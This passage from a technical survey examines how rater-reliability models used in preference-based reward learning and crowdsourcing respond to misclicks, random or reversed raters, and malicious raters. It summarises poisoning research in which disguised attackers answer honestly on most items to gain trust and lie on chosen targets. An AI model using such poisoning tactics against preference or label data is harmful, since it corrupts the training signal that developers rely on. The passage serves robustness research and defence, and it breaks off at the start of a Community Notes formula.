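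The rater's regression has no intercept, so a single error can bring γ to zero if its gap is large enough. In the example, this happens when the added error has a gap of 152, because the wrong answers' gaps then add up to the same total as the right answers' gaps. By the strict definition, the breakdown point is one label in 101. No realistic comparison has a gap that large, so in practice we should expect one error to shrink γ only part of the way to zero.

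Croux and colleagues also tested this on real data by adding one outlier to 39 measurements of how breathing affects blood vessels in the skin. As they moved the outlier further out on the wrong side, both slopes fell towards zero, and the share of correct classifications could drop to nearly 50%, no better than chance. They warn that this failure is hard to notice because the standard error doesn't go to infinity, as it does when a slope goes to infinity.

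Their remedy gives zero weight to points with unusual explanatory values, whatever the outcome. In simulations with 11 bad points added to 100 good ones, the weighted estimate stayed almost unbiased while the ordinary one did not. For a rater, this would mean leaving out comparisons with exceptionally large gaps when estimating γ. This would barely lower a good rater's estimated reliability, since correct answers on those pairs barely raise it. But those pairs are also the most useful for detecting a careless rater.

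### Why the flip model's penalty levels off

A flip model's error rate levels off on easy pairs, so moving an error from a gap of 10 to a gap of 20 barely changes its probability, and *q* stays at 0.95.

Correct answers on easy pairs also count more in a flip model, because they are direct evidence that the rater seldom flips. The same 100 correct answers at a gap of 10 raise *q* from 0.95 to 0.99. A flip model would treat one misclick in 101 easy comparisons as an error rate of about 1%, while a scaled model would cut its estimate of the rater's reliability by a fifth.

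### Numeric ratings and fixed error rates

An extreme error lowers a rater's estimated reliability even more when raters give numbers instead of choosing between options. *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems* (Fang, Sun and colleagues, 2021) describes the Gaussian truth model, in which each rater has a variance and the consensus on an item is an average that weights each rating by the inverse of its rater's variance. Leaving aside the model's priors, a rater's estimated variance is the mean squared distance of their ratings from the consensus.

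If 100 ratings from one rater have a mean squared error of 1, the rater's weight is 1. One more rating that is off by 30, perhaps from a typing slip, adds 900 to the sum of squares. The variance rises to 1,000/101 = 9.9 and the weight falls to 0.10. An error of 10 would have halved the weight. The penalty grows with the square of the error, whereas in the scaled model it grows roughly in proportion to the gap.

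This harsh penalty protects the item with the error. If four other raters with weight 1 also rated that item, the error would shift its average by 6 under equal weights, but by only 0.7 after the rater's weight is cut. However, the rater's 100 good ratings also lose nine tenths of their weight.

A second method that Fang and colleagues describe, conflict resolution on heterogeneous data, uses a logarithm to reduce the penalty. To weight a rater, it divides all raters' total squared distance from the consensus by that rater's own total, then takes the natural log. With ten raters, each with 100 ratings and a mean squared error of 1, every weight starts at log 10 = 2.30. If one rater then makes an error of 30, that rater's weight falls to 0.64 and the others' rise to 2.94. The rater's relative weight therefore falls by a factor of 4.6, compared with 10 without the logarithm.

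In the Dawid–Skene model, a misclick on the easiest pair costs the same as a bad guess on a near-tie. What matters is how many errors the rater has already made, because the weight of a vote, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) at accuracy *p*, changes fastest when errors are rare:

| Errors in 100 labels | Weight with no prior | Weight after adding one right and one wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Infinite | 4.62 |
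| 1 | 4.60 | 3.91 |
| 2 | 3.89 | 3.50 |

If this rater makes one error in 100, overruling them takes twelve unanimous raters of 60% accuracy. With two errors it takes ten, and with none, no number of such raters would be enough.

### When a perfect record gives infinite weight

In a joint model, an infinite weight exaggerates a good rater's skill and also makes that rater's answer the consensus on each item. The next round then compares the rater with their own answers and again finds no mistakes. EM started with any one rater at 100% accuracy, and the rest below it, would never leave that solution, even if the rater were guessing. If two raters with infinite weights disagree on an item, every possible true answer has probability zero and the formula divides zero by zero.

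The same thing can happen with numeric ratings. If we set the consensus equal to one rater's ratings and let that rater's variance shrink towards zero, the likelihood grows without limit. Maximizing the likelihood then means trusting that rater completely, whichever rater we chose. In the scaled model, increasing γ always improves the fit for a rater with no errors, so the estimate grows without limit.

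A prior prevents all of this by acting as a small amount of invented data. The right-hand column of the table above includes one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong one, so no accuracy can reach 100%. The Gaussian truth model's prior adds a positive constant to the sum of squares, which keeps the variance above zero. In the scaled model, the constant that Shejole and colleagues add to their reliability update serves as the prior. At its default value, a rater who is right 100 times out of 100 at a gap of 2 gets γ = 2.24 instead of infinity.

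For a rater with a perfect record, though, the estimated weight depends largely on the prior. Adding a tenth of an imaginary right answer and a tenth of a wrong one, instead of one of each, would raise the Dawid–Skene weight from 4.62 to 6.91 on the same data.

A prior that pulls reliability towards zero also does not protect a good rater from a gross error, because the error pulls the estimate in the same direction. If the rater with γ = 2.24 then makes one mistake at a gap of 10, γ falls to 1.40. For the rater who got 88 out of 100 right, the gross error lowers γ by 0.19 with the same prior and by 0.20 without it.

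### A trusted rater's mistake moves the scores more

Besides lowering the rater's estimated reliability, a gross error can distort the item scores when the model trusts the rater too much. In the scaled model, a wrong label pulls on the estimated gap between two items with strength γσ(γ*D*), which is close to γ when the pair is easy. A rare mistake therefore pushes the scores harder in the wrong direction when the rater is more reliable.

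Suppose 20 raters with γ = 1 compare two answers and 18 prefer A. The estimated gap is log(18/2) = 2.20. If one more rater wrongly chooses B, the gap falls to 2.09 when that rater has γ = 0.3, to 1.79 when γ = 1, and to 1.13 when γ = 3. In the last case, the added vote lowers the estimated chance that an ordinary rater (γ = 1) prefers A from 90% to 75%.

The reliability penalty limits this harm only for raters with few labels, and it lowers their estimated reliability too much. If the rater in the first example had judged 1,000 comparisons with the same accuracy, the error at a gap of 10 would lower γ only from 1.00 to 0.97, and the mistaken label would keep nearly all its weight.

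The lower reliability estimate also reduces the influence of the rater's good labels. On close pairs, the information a label carries about the scores is proportional to γ², so a fall in γ from 1.00 to 0.79 has the same effect as discarding 37% of the rater's labels on those pairs. In the flip model, the corresponding measure is (2*q* − 1)², and the loss is 18%.

The flip model also limits how strongly the gross error itself pulls on the score gap. At *q* = 0.95, the pull of a wrong answer is 0.61 when the gap is 2 but only 0.0009 when it is 10, because an error that extreme is much more likely to be a flip than evidence about the scores.

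Hosseini and colleagues observe that in the scaled model, a consistent rater's trust can grow without bound, so that a few labels that contradict the model dominate the training of the reward. To prevent this, they pass each rater's trust through a saturating function and then divide by the largest value. No rater's trust can then exceed 1, but the most trusted rater's mistakes still get full weight.

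A second change, meant to reduce the influence of random raters faster, multiplies each label's effect by trust again. The effect then depends on the square of trust, so a label from a rater with half the maximum trust has about a quarter of the maximum effect instead of half. This helps against random raters, but it also gives a trusted rater's misclick even more weight relative to an ordinary rater's correction. The experiments measured the robots' performance with random and reversed raters, but not with a good rater who makes a rare gross error.

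### Lapses in psychophysics

Psychophysicists have also found that a single lapse, such as a blink, can distort a good observer's results. They measure how a person's ability to detect a signal improves as the signal gets stronger, and they fit a curve that rises from chance to near-perfect performance. The curve's steepness corresponds to γ. Wichmann and Hill (2001), in *The Psychometric Function*, consider an observer who chooses between two alternatives in six blocks of 50 trials. On the last trial of the block with the strongest signal, the observer blinks and guesses wrongly, which lowers that block's score from 100% to 98%. The fitted slope at the curve's midpoint drops from 1.045 to 0.560.

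Their solution is to let the curve level off below 100%:

$$P(\text{correct at signal } x)=\tfrac12+\left(\tfrac12-\lambda\right)F(x)$$

Here *F* rises from 0 to 1 with the strength of the signal, and λ is the lapse rate, the error rate that remains however strong the signal is. Letting λ vary between 0 and 0.06 gave a fitted slope of 1.062 after the blink, close to its original value.

Wichmann and Hill then tested the idea on 672,000 simulated data sets, with true lapse rates from 0 to 5%. Assuming no lapses made the estimated slopes up to 30% too low, and the bias was largest when the tests included strong signals that observers almost always detect. More data did not remove this bias, and it shrank the margins of error around the wrong answer. Letting λ vary removed nearly all the bias with 480 or more trials, but with only 120 it tended to make the slope slightly too high.

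The fitted λ was a poor estimate of how often an observer lapsed, because lapses are rare and most are hidden among ordinary mistakes. This hardly matters to a psychophysicist who only wants the slope, but it could matter in a joint model if a developer used λ to decide which raters to dismiss. Treutwein and Strasburger, in *Fitting the psychometric function*, also estimate a lapse rate and use priors to keep it and the other parameters within plausible ranges.

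*Trial-history biases in evidence accumulation can give rise to apparent lapses* argues, using rats, that a bias carried over from earlier trials can produce errors that look like inattention. A rater who has just chosen the left-hand answer five times might make a similar error on an easy pair. The lapse term would protect the estimate of γ, but it would not reveal the cause of the error.

### Careless students and easy questions

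Test designers had tried the same correction twenty years earlier. Item response theory models a student's chance of answering a question correctly from the student's ability minus the question's difficulty. Barton and Lord (1981), in *An Upper Asymptote for the Three-Parameter Logistic Item-Response Model*, added a ceiling below 100%, so that even the best student could miss an easy question. The ceiling improved the likelihood on only two of four data sets and generally left estimated abilities unchanged. Jian, Dai and Deng (2021), in *The robust estimation of examinee ability based on the four-parameter logistic model*, report that research on the idea then stalled for a quarter of a century.

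That discouraging result does not carry over to the scaled model. In the standard test model, ability shifts the curve without changing its steepness, so a careless mistake on an easy question lowers the ability estimate no more than a mistake on a hard one. Jian and colleagues illustrate this with a ten-question test. A student who answers the five easiest questions correctly and misses the rest gets an ability estimate of 0.061. If the student also misses one of those five, the estimate falls to −0.755, whichever question it was. In a scaled model, missing the easiest question would lower the estimate the most.

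Their own method allows for carelessness on 2% of questions and also for lucky guesses. It gives an estimate of −0.709 for a student who misses the hardest of the five questions and 0.056 for one who misses the easiest, which is almost the same as the 0.068 it gives with no slip. The allowance may also matter in adaptive tests, which choose each question based on earlier answers. Jian and colleagues cite simulations in which it reduced the error in the estimates of able students who missed the first two questions.

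### Lapse terms in reward learning

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017) assumes a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, on the grounds that people make some mistakes however large the difference between two options is. Half of random answers are right by luck, so this is equivalent to a flip model with *q* = 0.95 for every rater.

The 10% was an assumption, not an estimate. In Wichmann and Hill's simulations, fixing the lapse rate in advance worked only when the fixed value was within about one percentage point of the true rate, and a single observer's fitted rate could range from 0 to 5% across experiments. Using the same rate for all raters would probably be wrong for many of them.

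More recent methods estimate the rate. RE-PO learns a flip probability during language-model training, and Hosseini and colleagues fit one for each rater as a comparison with their own method. Both leave the multiplier on the gap at 1, so they can't distinguish a rater who is vague on close pairs from one who misclicks on easy ones. A model with both parameters would be

$$P(\text{right at gap } g)=\lambda+(1-2\lambda)\,\sigma(\gamma g)$$

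which has the same form as the psychophysicists' curve. For the rater with 88 right answers out of 100 at a gap of 2, and 100 out of 101 at a gap of 10, it gives λ = 0.01 and γ = 1.03. The scaled model alone gives 0.80.

This correction works only with enough easy comparisons. Without the 100 right answers at a gap of 10, the only evidence on easy pairs is the single error, and the best fit treats every mistake as a lapse, with γ going to infinity. Capping λ at 0.06, as in psychophysics, still gives γ = 1.31, which overstates the rater's skill. A developer who wants to estimate lapse rates should therefore include some easy pairs for every rater, or use a prior that pools information about lapses across raters.

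The closest experiment to this problem used far more errors. Hosseini and colleagues simulated three reliable raters and a fourth who gave reversed answers 25% or 50% of the time. Their version of the scaled model gave the fourth rater a trust near or slightly above zero, and their method still recovered the right direction for the scores in every run. This confirms that the scaled model discounts a rater whose errors don't depend on the gap, but it doesn't show how much trust a good rater loses after one such error.

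They also compared the two kinds of model on a simulated walking robot, with two reliable raters, two random ones and one who reversed every preference. The flip model reached a return of about 850 and later fell to roughly 700, while their full method, which adds extra weighting against random raters to the scaled model, held at around 950. But the flip model lacked that weighting, and the simulated raters differed only in the multiplier on the gap, as the scaled model assumes. The simulation also didn't include occasional misclicks by good raters.

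## Raters who are always random or always reversed

A joint model handles a consistently bad rater much better than a good rater who makes one gross error. Every label from a consistently bad rater is evidence of the same fault, which one number can describe. In a scaled model, a rater who guesses gets a reliability near zero, and a rater who reverses every preference gets a negative reliability, so the model can still learn from the reversed labels.

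### How the reliabilities separate

A rater who guesses is right half the time at every gap. If the rater's γ is above zero, a wrong answer lowers it more than a right answer at the same gap raises it, so γ falls on average. If γ is below zero, the opposite holds and γ rises on average. Hosseini and colleagues prove that the average update is always towards zero while the scores are fixed, though single updates can overshoot. With 100 guesses at a gap of 2, the estimate of γ has a standard error of 0.1. On close pairs, a rater with γ = 0.1 counts for 1% as much as one with γ = 1.

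A rater who gets 12 of those 100 comparisons right has γ = −1.00, whereas the earlier rater who got 88 right has γ = 1.00. The equations for the scores multiply every win and loss by γ, so this rater's vote for A counts as a vote for B. Jin and colleagues describe such a rater as someone who scores each item as a constant minus its true score. The size of γ measures the rater's skill, and its sign shows whether to invert the answers.

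Inverting a reversed rater's answers is better than discarding them. Suppose two raters are right 90% of the time and a third is wrong 90% of the time, with independent errors. A majority vote is right 82.8% of the time. Dropping the third rater and breaking ties at random raises this to 90%, while inverting the third rater's answers instead raises it to 97.2%.

The other models can also ignore random raters and reverse the votes of reversed ones. In the Dawid–Skene model, a rater with 10% accuracy has a vote weight of −2.20. A rater who picks the left-hand answer 95% of the time, whichever answer is better, has a weight of log(0.95/0.95) = 0. In a flip model, *q* falls below one half for a reversed rater.

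The Dawid–Skene model can work even when a large majority of raters answer at random. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (Gao and Zhou, 2013) compares it with majority voting when a few raters are always right and the rest guess. With 100 experts among 10,000 raters, a majority vote is wrong about 16% of the time. The Dawid–Skene model can identify the experts if there are enough items, because experts always agree with one another and guessers agree only half the time. Its error rate then falls exponentially with the number of experts.

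The guarantee doesn't directly apply to comparisons because it relies on a starting rule that works only if one of the two labels is correct noticeably more often than the other. When a website randomly chooses which answer to show on the left, each side is correct half the time, so the rule fails.

The advantage also depends on raters behaving the same way on every item. In Gao and Zhou's counterexample, half the raters are 80% accurate on common items and guess on rare ones, and the other half do the reverse. If 100 of 10,000 items are rare, the Dawid–Skene model gives nearly all the weight to the first group, so the model's answers on the rare items are close to guesses. With 100 raters, a majority vote would be right more than 99.9% of the time on both kinds of item.

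### Adding bad raters to the face data

Shejole and colleagues tested the effect of raters who always behave badly by adding simulated ones to the face-age comparisons. In three separate tests, the added raters chose at random, always favoured one side of the screen, or gave inverted answers. A fourth test mixed the three types equally. The original pool had 4,091 raters. The largest test added 0.8 times as many, so simulated raters made up 44.4% of the enlarged pool. Each added rater made as many comparisons, on average, as an original one.

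Accounting for rater reliability made little difference on the original data. But as the share of bad raters grew, plain Bradley–Terry lost much of its accuracy, Crowd-BT lost less, and the scaled models lost the least.

We expect inverted raters to do the most damage to a model that ignores reliability. If the original raters are right 80% of the time, adding random raters until they make up 44.4% of the pool lowers the share of right labels to 67%. Adding the same number of raters who are wrong 80% of the time lowers it to 53%, which leaves very little signal. Random labels add noise without favouring either answer, so more data can make up for them.

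This experiment provides little evidence about gross errors, because the face data already excluded raters who failed on large age gaps. Pavlichenko and Ustalov (2021) report in *IMDB-WIKI-SbS* that they recruited from the top half of a crowdsourcing platform's workers and put a test pair with an age gap of more than 20 years on every page. More than two fifths of the ordinary pairs also have gaps that large and so are easy to judge, but the raters most likely to get them wrong are missing from the data.

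The inverted raters also never outnumbered the original ones, and in the mixed test they made up less than 15% of the pool. Shejole and colleagues started every reliability at 0.8, which assumes that raters are mostly right. That assumption held for most of the raters in these tests.

### Two solutions with the same likelihood

That assumption matters because reversing the sign of every score and every reliability leaves the scaled model's predictions unchanged. The two solutions therefore have the same likelihood, and the labels alone are not enough to determine which is correct.

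Bonald and Combes (2016), in *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing*, show the same ambiguity in a simple form of the Dawid–Skene model, where rater *k* has a single accuracy *p*<sub>k</sub>. Write θ<sub>k</sub> for 2*p*<sub>k</sub> − 1, which is 1 for a perfect rater, 0 for a guesser and −1 for a rater who is always wrong. If *C*<sub>ij</sub> is twice the rate at which raters *i* and *j* agree, minus 1, then *C*<sub>ij</sub> = θ<sub>i</sub>θ<sub>j</sub> and

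$$\theta_k^2=\frac{C_{ik}\,C_{jk}}{C_{ij}}$$

Suppose raters 1 and 2 agree on 74% of items, 1 and 3 on 70%, and 2 and 3 on 65%. The values of *C* are 0.48, 0.40 and 0.30, so θ<sub>1</sub>² = 0.64, and rater 1 is right either 90% or 10% of the time. The three accuracies are either 90%, 80% and 75%, or 10%, 20% and 25%, and we couldn't tell which from any number of further labels. Bonald and Combes rule out the second solution by assuming that the θ values add up to more than zero. They also need at least three raters who aren't guessing.

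Hosseini and colleagues prove a similar result for the scaled model. Their theorem has two conditions:

1. Chains of comparisons, made by raters with non-zero reliability, link all the items.
2. Chains of raters link everyone with non-zero reliability, and each rater in a chain has judged at least one of the same pairs as the next, with unequal scores.

Suppose two sets of parameters, (*s*, γ) and (*s*′, γ′), give the same probability for every observed comparison. Then there are constants *a* ≠ 0 and *b* such that

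$$s'_i = a\,s_i + b \quad\text{for every item } i,\qquad \gamma'_k=\frac{\gamma_k}{a}\quad\text{for every rater } k$$

In the proof, because σ never takes the same value twice, equal probabilities require γ<sub>k</sub>(*s*<sub>i</sub> − *s*<sub>j</sub>) = γ′<sub>k</sub>(*s*′<sub>i</sub> − *s*′<sub>j</sub>). For each rater, all the new score gaps must therefore be the same multiple of the old ones. Two raters who share a pair must have the same multiple, so the chains make it the same for all raters.

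The constant *b* is harmless because only gaps matter. The size of *a* sets the units, and Hosseini and colleagues fix it by scaling the largest reliability to 1 in absolute value. That leaves *a* = 1, which gives the true ranking, or *a* = −1, which reverses it.

The second condition is stricter than necessary. If one rater compares A with B and B with C, and another compares only A with C, they share no pair, but the first rater's two gaps add up to the gap between A and C. That is enough to compare their reliabilities. This is useful for the face data, where only one rater judged each pair but each photo appears in about 55 comparisons. The theorem also assumes unlimited data, so it does not show how accurate the estimates are with a few hundred labels.

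### How the starting point chooses

Both solutions fit equally well, so the algorithm's starting point determines which one it reaches. TriTrust-PBRL, the method of Hosseini and colleagues, starts every rater at the same positive reliability and every score at zero. The first update therefore counts all raters equally and moves the scores in the direction of the majority of labels. Raters who agree with that direction gain reliability, while the reliability of those who consistently oppose it becomes negative.

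To test this, they simulated panels of four raters who each judged 256 pairs. They compared starting scores of zero with random starting scores whose typical gap was 1.4, and counted a run as correct if the learned scores correlated above 0.5 with the true ones. The table gives the share of correct runs out of 200.

| Panel | Scores start at zero | Large random start |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 random | 100% | 18% |
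| 3 reliable, 1 reversed | 100% | 36% |
| 1 reliable, 3 reversed | 0% | 62.5% |

Hosseini and colleagues say the random start does poorly because it points in an arbitrary direction, and the raters who happen to agree with that direction then reinforce it. This process would give the right solution about half the time, so it doesn't explain rates of 18% and 36%.

Their settings suggest a further cause. Each raw reliability starts at 0.01, and dividing by the largest one makes the first update a hundred times larger. Random scores don't fit any rater's labels, so this update lowers every rater's reliability. By a rough calculation, the drop is about 0.04 for a typical starting gap of 1.4, which is enough to make all four reliabilities negative. The model would then invert every rater's labels and tend to learn the opposite of what most raters said. This would also explain why the large random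 start did better when three of the four raters were reversed.

With a starting gap of 0.5, the same calculation gives a drop of only 0.007, so the reliabilities stay positive. Consistent with this, panels with more reliable than reversed raters reached the right solution in at least 92% of runs for starting gaps up to 0.5, roughly the default for a neural network. At a starting gap of 6, a panel of three reliable raters and one reversed rater did so in only 16% of runs.

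Shejole and colleagues report that starting every rater at −0.8 instead of 0.8 gave identical performance, which they attribute to the symmetry of the likelihood. But under that symmetry, the reversed ranking should fit equally well, so some other step must have restored the direction. In their simulations, they drew reliabilities evenly from −1 to 1, so about half the raters were reversed and the labels barely favoured either direction, yet the scaled models still scored well. If the evaluation used the true ranking to set the direction, these results show that the methods can recover a ranking up to reversal, but not that they can identify the correct direction.

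### Robots that learn from reversed raters

Hosseini and colleagues also used their method to train simulated robots on labels from three reliable raters and one reversed rater. They compared it with PEBBLE, which gives every rater equal weight, and with RIME and MCP, which are meant to cope with individual bad labels. On a task in which a robot arm sweeps an object into a target, their method succeeded about 85% of the time, compared with 100% for a robot trained on the true reward. RIME succeeded about half as often as their method, and PEBBLE and MCP almost never did. On a running task, their method earned a return of about 800, compared with at most 570 for the other three methods.

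The differences were smaller when the fourth rater guessed instead of reversing. RIME and MCP are designed to handle bad labels one at a time, without using the raters' identities, so a consistently reversed rater is an unusually hard case for them. The comparison shows how much rater identities help when the bad rater behaves exactly as the scaled model assumes.

A reversed rater can be more useful than a random one. On a walking task with two reliable raters and three random ones, the return after 500 comparisons was 263. Replacing one random rater with a reversed one raised it to 533. This kind of replacement helped in three of the four pairs of panels that could be compared, but the advantage had disappeared by 3,000 comparisons. Each panel had only five runs, so the exact figures are uncertain.

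Random raters can also do harm before their estimated reliability reaches zero. In the walking experiment described earlier, which had two random raters, the return levelled off at about 550 without the extra weighting against random raters, compared with 950 for the full method.

Inversion works less well when a rater reverses only some answers. In the four-rater simulations, a rater with weaker reversed preferences got a proportionally smaller negative reliability. But when the rater described earlier reversed 25% or 50% of answers, the model discounted that rater's answers without inverting them.

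At a gap of 2, a rater who would normally be right 88% of the time is right 69% of the time after reversing a random quarter of the answers, which gives γ = 0.40. If the rater reverses a random half, γ is zero. A single number per rater captures the average direction of the answers but not which ones were reversed, so it offers little protection against a rater who lies only on chosen items.

### A majority rule

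Hosseini and colleagues ran the method on all 66 possible mixtures of ten reliable, random and reversed raters, 100 times each, to find where it fails. Starting from zero scores, it found the right solution in about 99% of runs when reliable raters outnumbered reversed ones. It did about as well as chance when the numbers were equal, and it learned the reversed ranking when reversed raters outnumbered reliable ones. With the large random start, it succeeded in only about 57% of runs on average, even when reliable raters outnumbered reversed ones.

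Random raters hardly affected this threshold, although a large number of them could make it less sharp. The "reliable majority" the method needs therefore means that reliable raters outnumber reversed ones, not that they make up most of the panel.

Comparing the number of reliable and reversed raters works in this experiment because the reversed raters were wrong as consistently as the reliable ones were right. In general, the total reliability matters, as in Bonald and Combes's condition. Suppose three honest raters are each right 60% of the time and a fourth deliberately gives the wrong answer 95% of the time. Their θ values are 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and −0.9, which add up to −0.3. Gao and Zhou choose between the two solutions by requiring the average accuracy to exceed one half. The true average here is 46%, so their rule would select the reversed solution, in which the honest raters are right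 40% of the time and the fourth is right 95% of the time.

Finding the right signs also takes more data as the total approaches zero. Bonald and Combes prove that in the hardest cases, halving the total quadruples the number of items needed.

Inverting the labels of raters who seem reversed makes the results much better when most raters are reliable, but much worse when most are reversed. Suppose ten raters compare the same two answers, and a reliable rater picks the better one 90% of the time while a reversed rater picks it 10% of the time. With six reliable and four reversed raters, 58% of the labels favour the better answer, so a plain Bradley–Terry model would give it a probability of 58%. A model that has correctly inverted the four reversed raters would give it 90%. If one reliable rater becomes reversed, the panel is tied. If a second does, the plain model's probability falls to 42%,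 but the inverting model's falls to 10% because it has inverted the reliable raters instead.

The two solutions have the same likelihood, so the quality of the fit can't reveal this failure. More labels from the same panel don't correct it. On the walking task, extra comparisons brought much less improvement when reversed raters dominated. Some outside evidence, such as a few comparisons with known answers, would be enough to choose between the two rankings. That evidence would not justify inverting the labels of raters who simply have different preferences, and Hosseini and colleagues warn against using negative reliability that way.

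## Malicious raters who are accurate most of the time

A rater who lies only on a few chosen items is harder for a joint model to handle than one who reverses every answer, because the honest answers raise the rater's estimated reliability, which also gives the lies more weight.

### How much a lie can weigh

A rater hired to promote a product might lie on the five comparisons in 100 that involve it and answer the other 95 correctly. If the Dawid–Skene model estimates this rater's accuracy at its true average of 95%, it gives every vote a weight of log(0.95/0.05) = 2.94, or odds of 19 to 1 in favor of the rater's answer. The five votes on the product get the same weight, although they are always wrong and should count for the opposite answer.

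An honest rater who is right 80% of the time has odds of only 4 to 1, so two of them who agree have combined odds of 16 to 1. If both choose the better answer and the liar, whose odds are 19 to 1, chooses the worse one, the model favours the worse answer by 19 to 16. Two such liars outweigh four honest raters by 361 to 256.

EM can then increase the liar's advantage. Suppose only the liar and the two honest raters judged the five comparisons, while many other raters have settled the answers to all the others. In the first round, the lie has a 0.54 probability of being correct on each of the five. The maximization step therefore counts each lie as 0.54 of a right answer, which raises the liar's estimated accuracy to 97.7% and lowers the honest raters' from 80% to 77.3%. That probability rises to 0.79 in the second round, 0.90 in the third and 0.96 in the fourth. The accuracy estimates approach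 100% for the liar and 75% for the honest raters.

A careless rater who makes random errors on five comparisons in 100 also gets a weight of 2.94, which is appropriate because each of their votes has a 95% chance of being right. The two raters differ only in which comparisons they get wrong. A malicious rater also gets more weight by lying less often. One who lied on 20 comparisons in 100 would have a weight of 1.39, and one who lied on half would have a weight of zero.

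A scaled model penalizes errors more when the gap is large. The earlier rater, with 88 right answers out of 100 at a gap of 2, has a γ of 1.00. Five added lies at a gap of 10 would lower γ to 0.29, but five at a gap of 0.5 would lower it only to 0.96. The heavy penalty that hurts a good rater who misclicks is therefore useful against blatant lies, but it offers little protection on close pairs, where honest raters are often split and a few votes can decide the outcome.

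### Attacks on Dawid–Skene labels

Most experiments with such raters come from crowdsourcing research between 2018 and 2023, on tasks such as deciding whether two listings describe the same product. Miao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Attack under Disguise*, added simulated malicious raters to three real datasets, at shares from 3% to 27%. They assumed that the attacker knew the aggregation method and every honest label. The malicious raters agreed with the honest ones where they had little chance of changing the result, and lied where they had a better chance.

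| Question | Items | Honest labels per item | Dawid–Skene answers changed at 27% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this smile genuine? | 2,134 | 8.3 | Nearly 50% |
| Are these the same product? | 8,315 | 3 | At most about 30% |
| Is this tweet positive about the company? | 1,000 | 20 | About 2% |

In the smile data, two malicious raters working alongside 64 honest ones changed more than 10% of the answers. They labelled 250 images each, and those 500 labels changed over 213 answers. Raters who always contradicted the estimated truth had little effect, because the model gave them very low reliabilities. The model estimated high accuracies for the disguised raters on both labels, so a developer who removed the lowest-scoring raters would have kept them.

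The 20 labels per tweet probably explain much of the resistance in the tweet data. The number of labels can't be the only factor, because the product data had the fewest labels per item and still changed less than the smile data. Genuine smiles may be harder to recognize, which would leave more images with nearly even votes.

These percentages count every changed answer, including any that changed from wrong to right. Tahmasebian, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Crowdsourcing Under Data Poisoning Attacks*, criticize this metric for that reason and measure accuracy against known answers instead.

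### Indiscriminate and targeted lying

Tahmasebian and colleagues compared eight aggregation methods on the product data, a tweet dataset, and simulated labels. When malicious raters lied on every item, the Dawid–Skene model was among the most robust because it could identify them from their many disagreements with the honest majority. Its accuracy held up well while malicious raters were few, but collapsed once they made up roughly 40% to 50% of the pool, enough to determine the consensus.

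The ranking changed when the malicious raters lied only on a target set (20% of the product items or 10% of the tweets). The Dawid–Skene model and a related Bayesian model had the lowest accuracy on the targeted items. Both learn an average error rate for each rater, and the malicious raters' averages came mostly from honest answers. Accuracy under both models recovered when these raters had to spread their lies over a much larger target set, because lies then made up more of each rater's answers.

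Overall accuracy is a poor way to detect this kind of attack. In the experiments, it rose as malicious raters joined, because those raters answered most items correctly. Suppose a method gets 90% of items right before attackers target a tenth of them. The attackers' honest answers then raise accuracy on the other items to 95%, while their lies cut accuracy on the targeted items to 50%. Overall accuracy would rise to 90.5%, and a developer who audits random items would see a slight improvement.

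Two methods resisted targeted lies much better. One is a neural network that does not explicitly estimate each rater's reliability. The other is a form of majority voting that penalizes raters for unusual answers on disputed items. It ignores items on which everyone agrees, so a liar gains no credit from them, which may partly explain why it did well.

More labels per item made both kinds of attack harder, while more labels per rater made no significant difference. For example, when the product-promoting rater lies about a comparison that only two honest raters of 80% accuracy have labeled, the false label always determines the result. With 19 such honest raters, it does so only if at least nine of them are wrong, which happens on about 0.7% of comparisons.

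Tahmasebian and colleagues also tested partial disguise, in which malicious raters answered honestly on a random share of items. Under majority voting, every honest answer weakened the attack. Under the more robust methods, a small share of honest answers made the attack more damaging because the malicious raters were harder to identify, but a large share weakened it. The Dawid–Skene model still estimated the disguised raters' average accuracy well. Its assumption of fixed error rates holds when raters answer honestly at random, but not when their honesty depends on the item.

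### When the attacker doesn't know the method

In *Black-Box Data Poisoning Attacks on Crowdsourcing* (2023), Chen, Yang and colleagues dropped the assumption that attackers know the aggregation method. They also let malicious raters choose which items to label, as many websites do. They designed attacks against one method and tested them on eight. Attacks designed against the Dawid–Skene model or a simpler version of it turned an average of 11% to 55% of correct answers into wrong ones, depending on the dataset, so keeping the aggregation method secret gives little protection.

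Each dataset had five malicious raters, about 3% to 6% of all its raters, and each of the five labelled half of the items. That works out to between 11% and 45% of the labels. On the product data, where the attack did the most damage, a malicious rater gave about 4,158 labels, while an average honest rater gave 142. Limiting the number of labels per rater would have weakened this attack considerably.

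The attackers also knew the honest labels. When they could see those labels for only 30% of the items and labelled only those items, the success rate was below 2% on all four datasets.

A test of ten questions with known answers did not reliably identify the malicious raters. Malicious raters averaged 81.7% across the four datasets, almost the same as the honest raters' 81.4%. They scored higher on two datasets (87% against 80%, and 91% against 79%) and lower on the other two (75% against 84%, and 74% against 84%). One would expect this from questions chosen at random, because such a test also measures average honesty. A rater who lies on 5% of items would answer all ten correctly 60% of the time, while an honest rater with 80% accuracy would do so 11% of the time.

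### Numeric ratings

Malicious raters can also gain extra weight this way when they give numerical ratings. Fang and colleagues tested this on the Emotion dataset, in which 38 raters scored 700 short texts from −100 to 100, with ten ratings per text. An attack with 10% malicious raters produced an average squared error of 93.69 on the targeted texts under conflict resolution on heterogeneous data, the method with logarithmic weights. The typical shift was therefore about 9.7 points on the 200-point scale.

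At that share, each targeted text had only one malicious rating alongside ten honest ones. With equal weights, the malicious rating would have to be about 107 points away from the honest average to cause such a shift. But the experiment kept malicious ratings within the range of the honest ones, which suggests that much of the effect came from malicious raters receiving extra weight. In a test with 20% malicious raters, those raters received higher weights than the honest ones. They had stopped trying to shift targets they could hardly move and rated those much as everyone else did.

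A filter for extreme values would not remove these ratings. Fang and colleagues propose two defences, one that uses medians and one that removes influential raters, but find that both can still fail when there are many malicious raters.

### Community Notes

Few researchers have tested joint models of preferences against raters who lie only on chosen items. In Hosseini and colleagues' robot experiments, the part-time adversary reversed a random share of answers, and most poisoning experiments on language models flip labels without modelling who gave them. The closest recent evidence comes from Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X. Contributors write short notes about misleading posts, and others rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0).

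The core of the system predicts the rating that rater *u* gives to note *n* as

$$\hat r_{un}=\mu+i_u+i_n+f_u f_n$$

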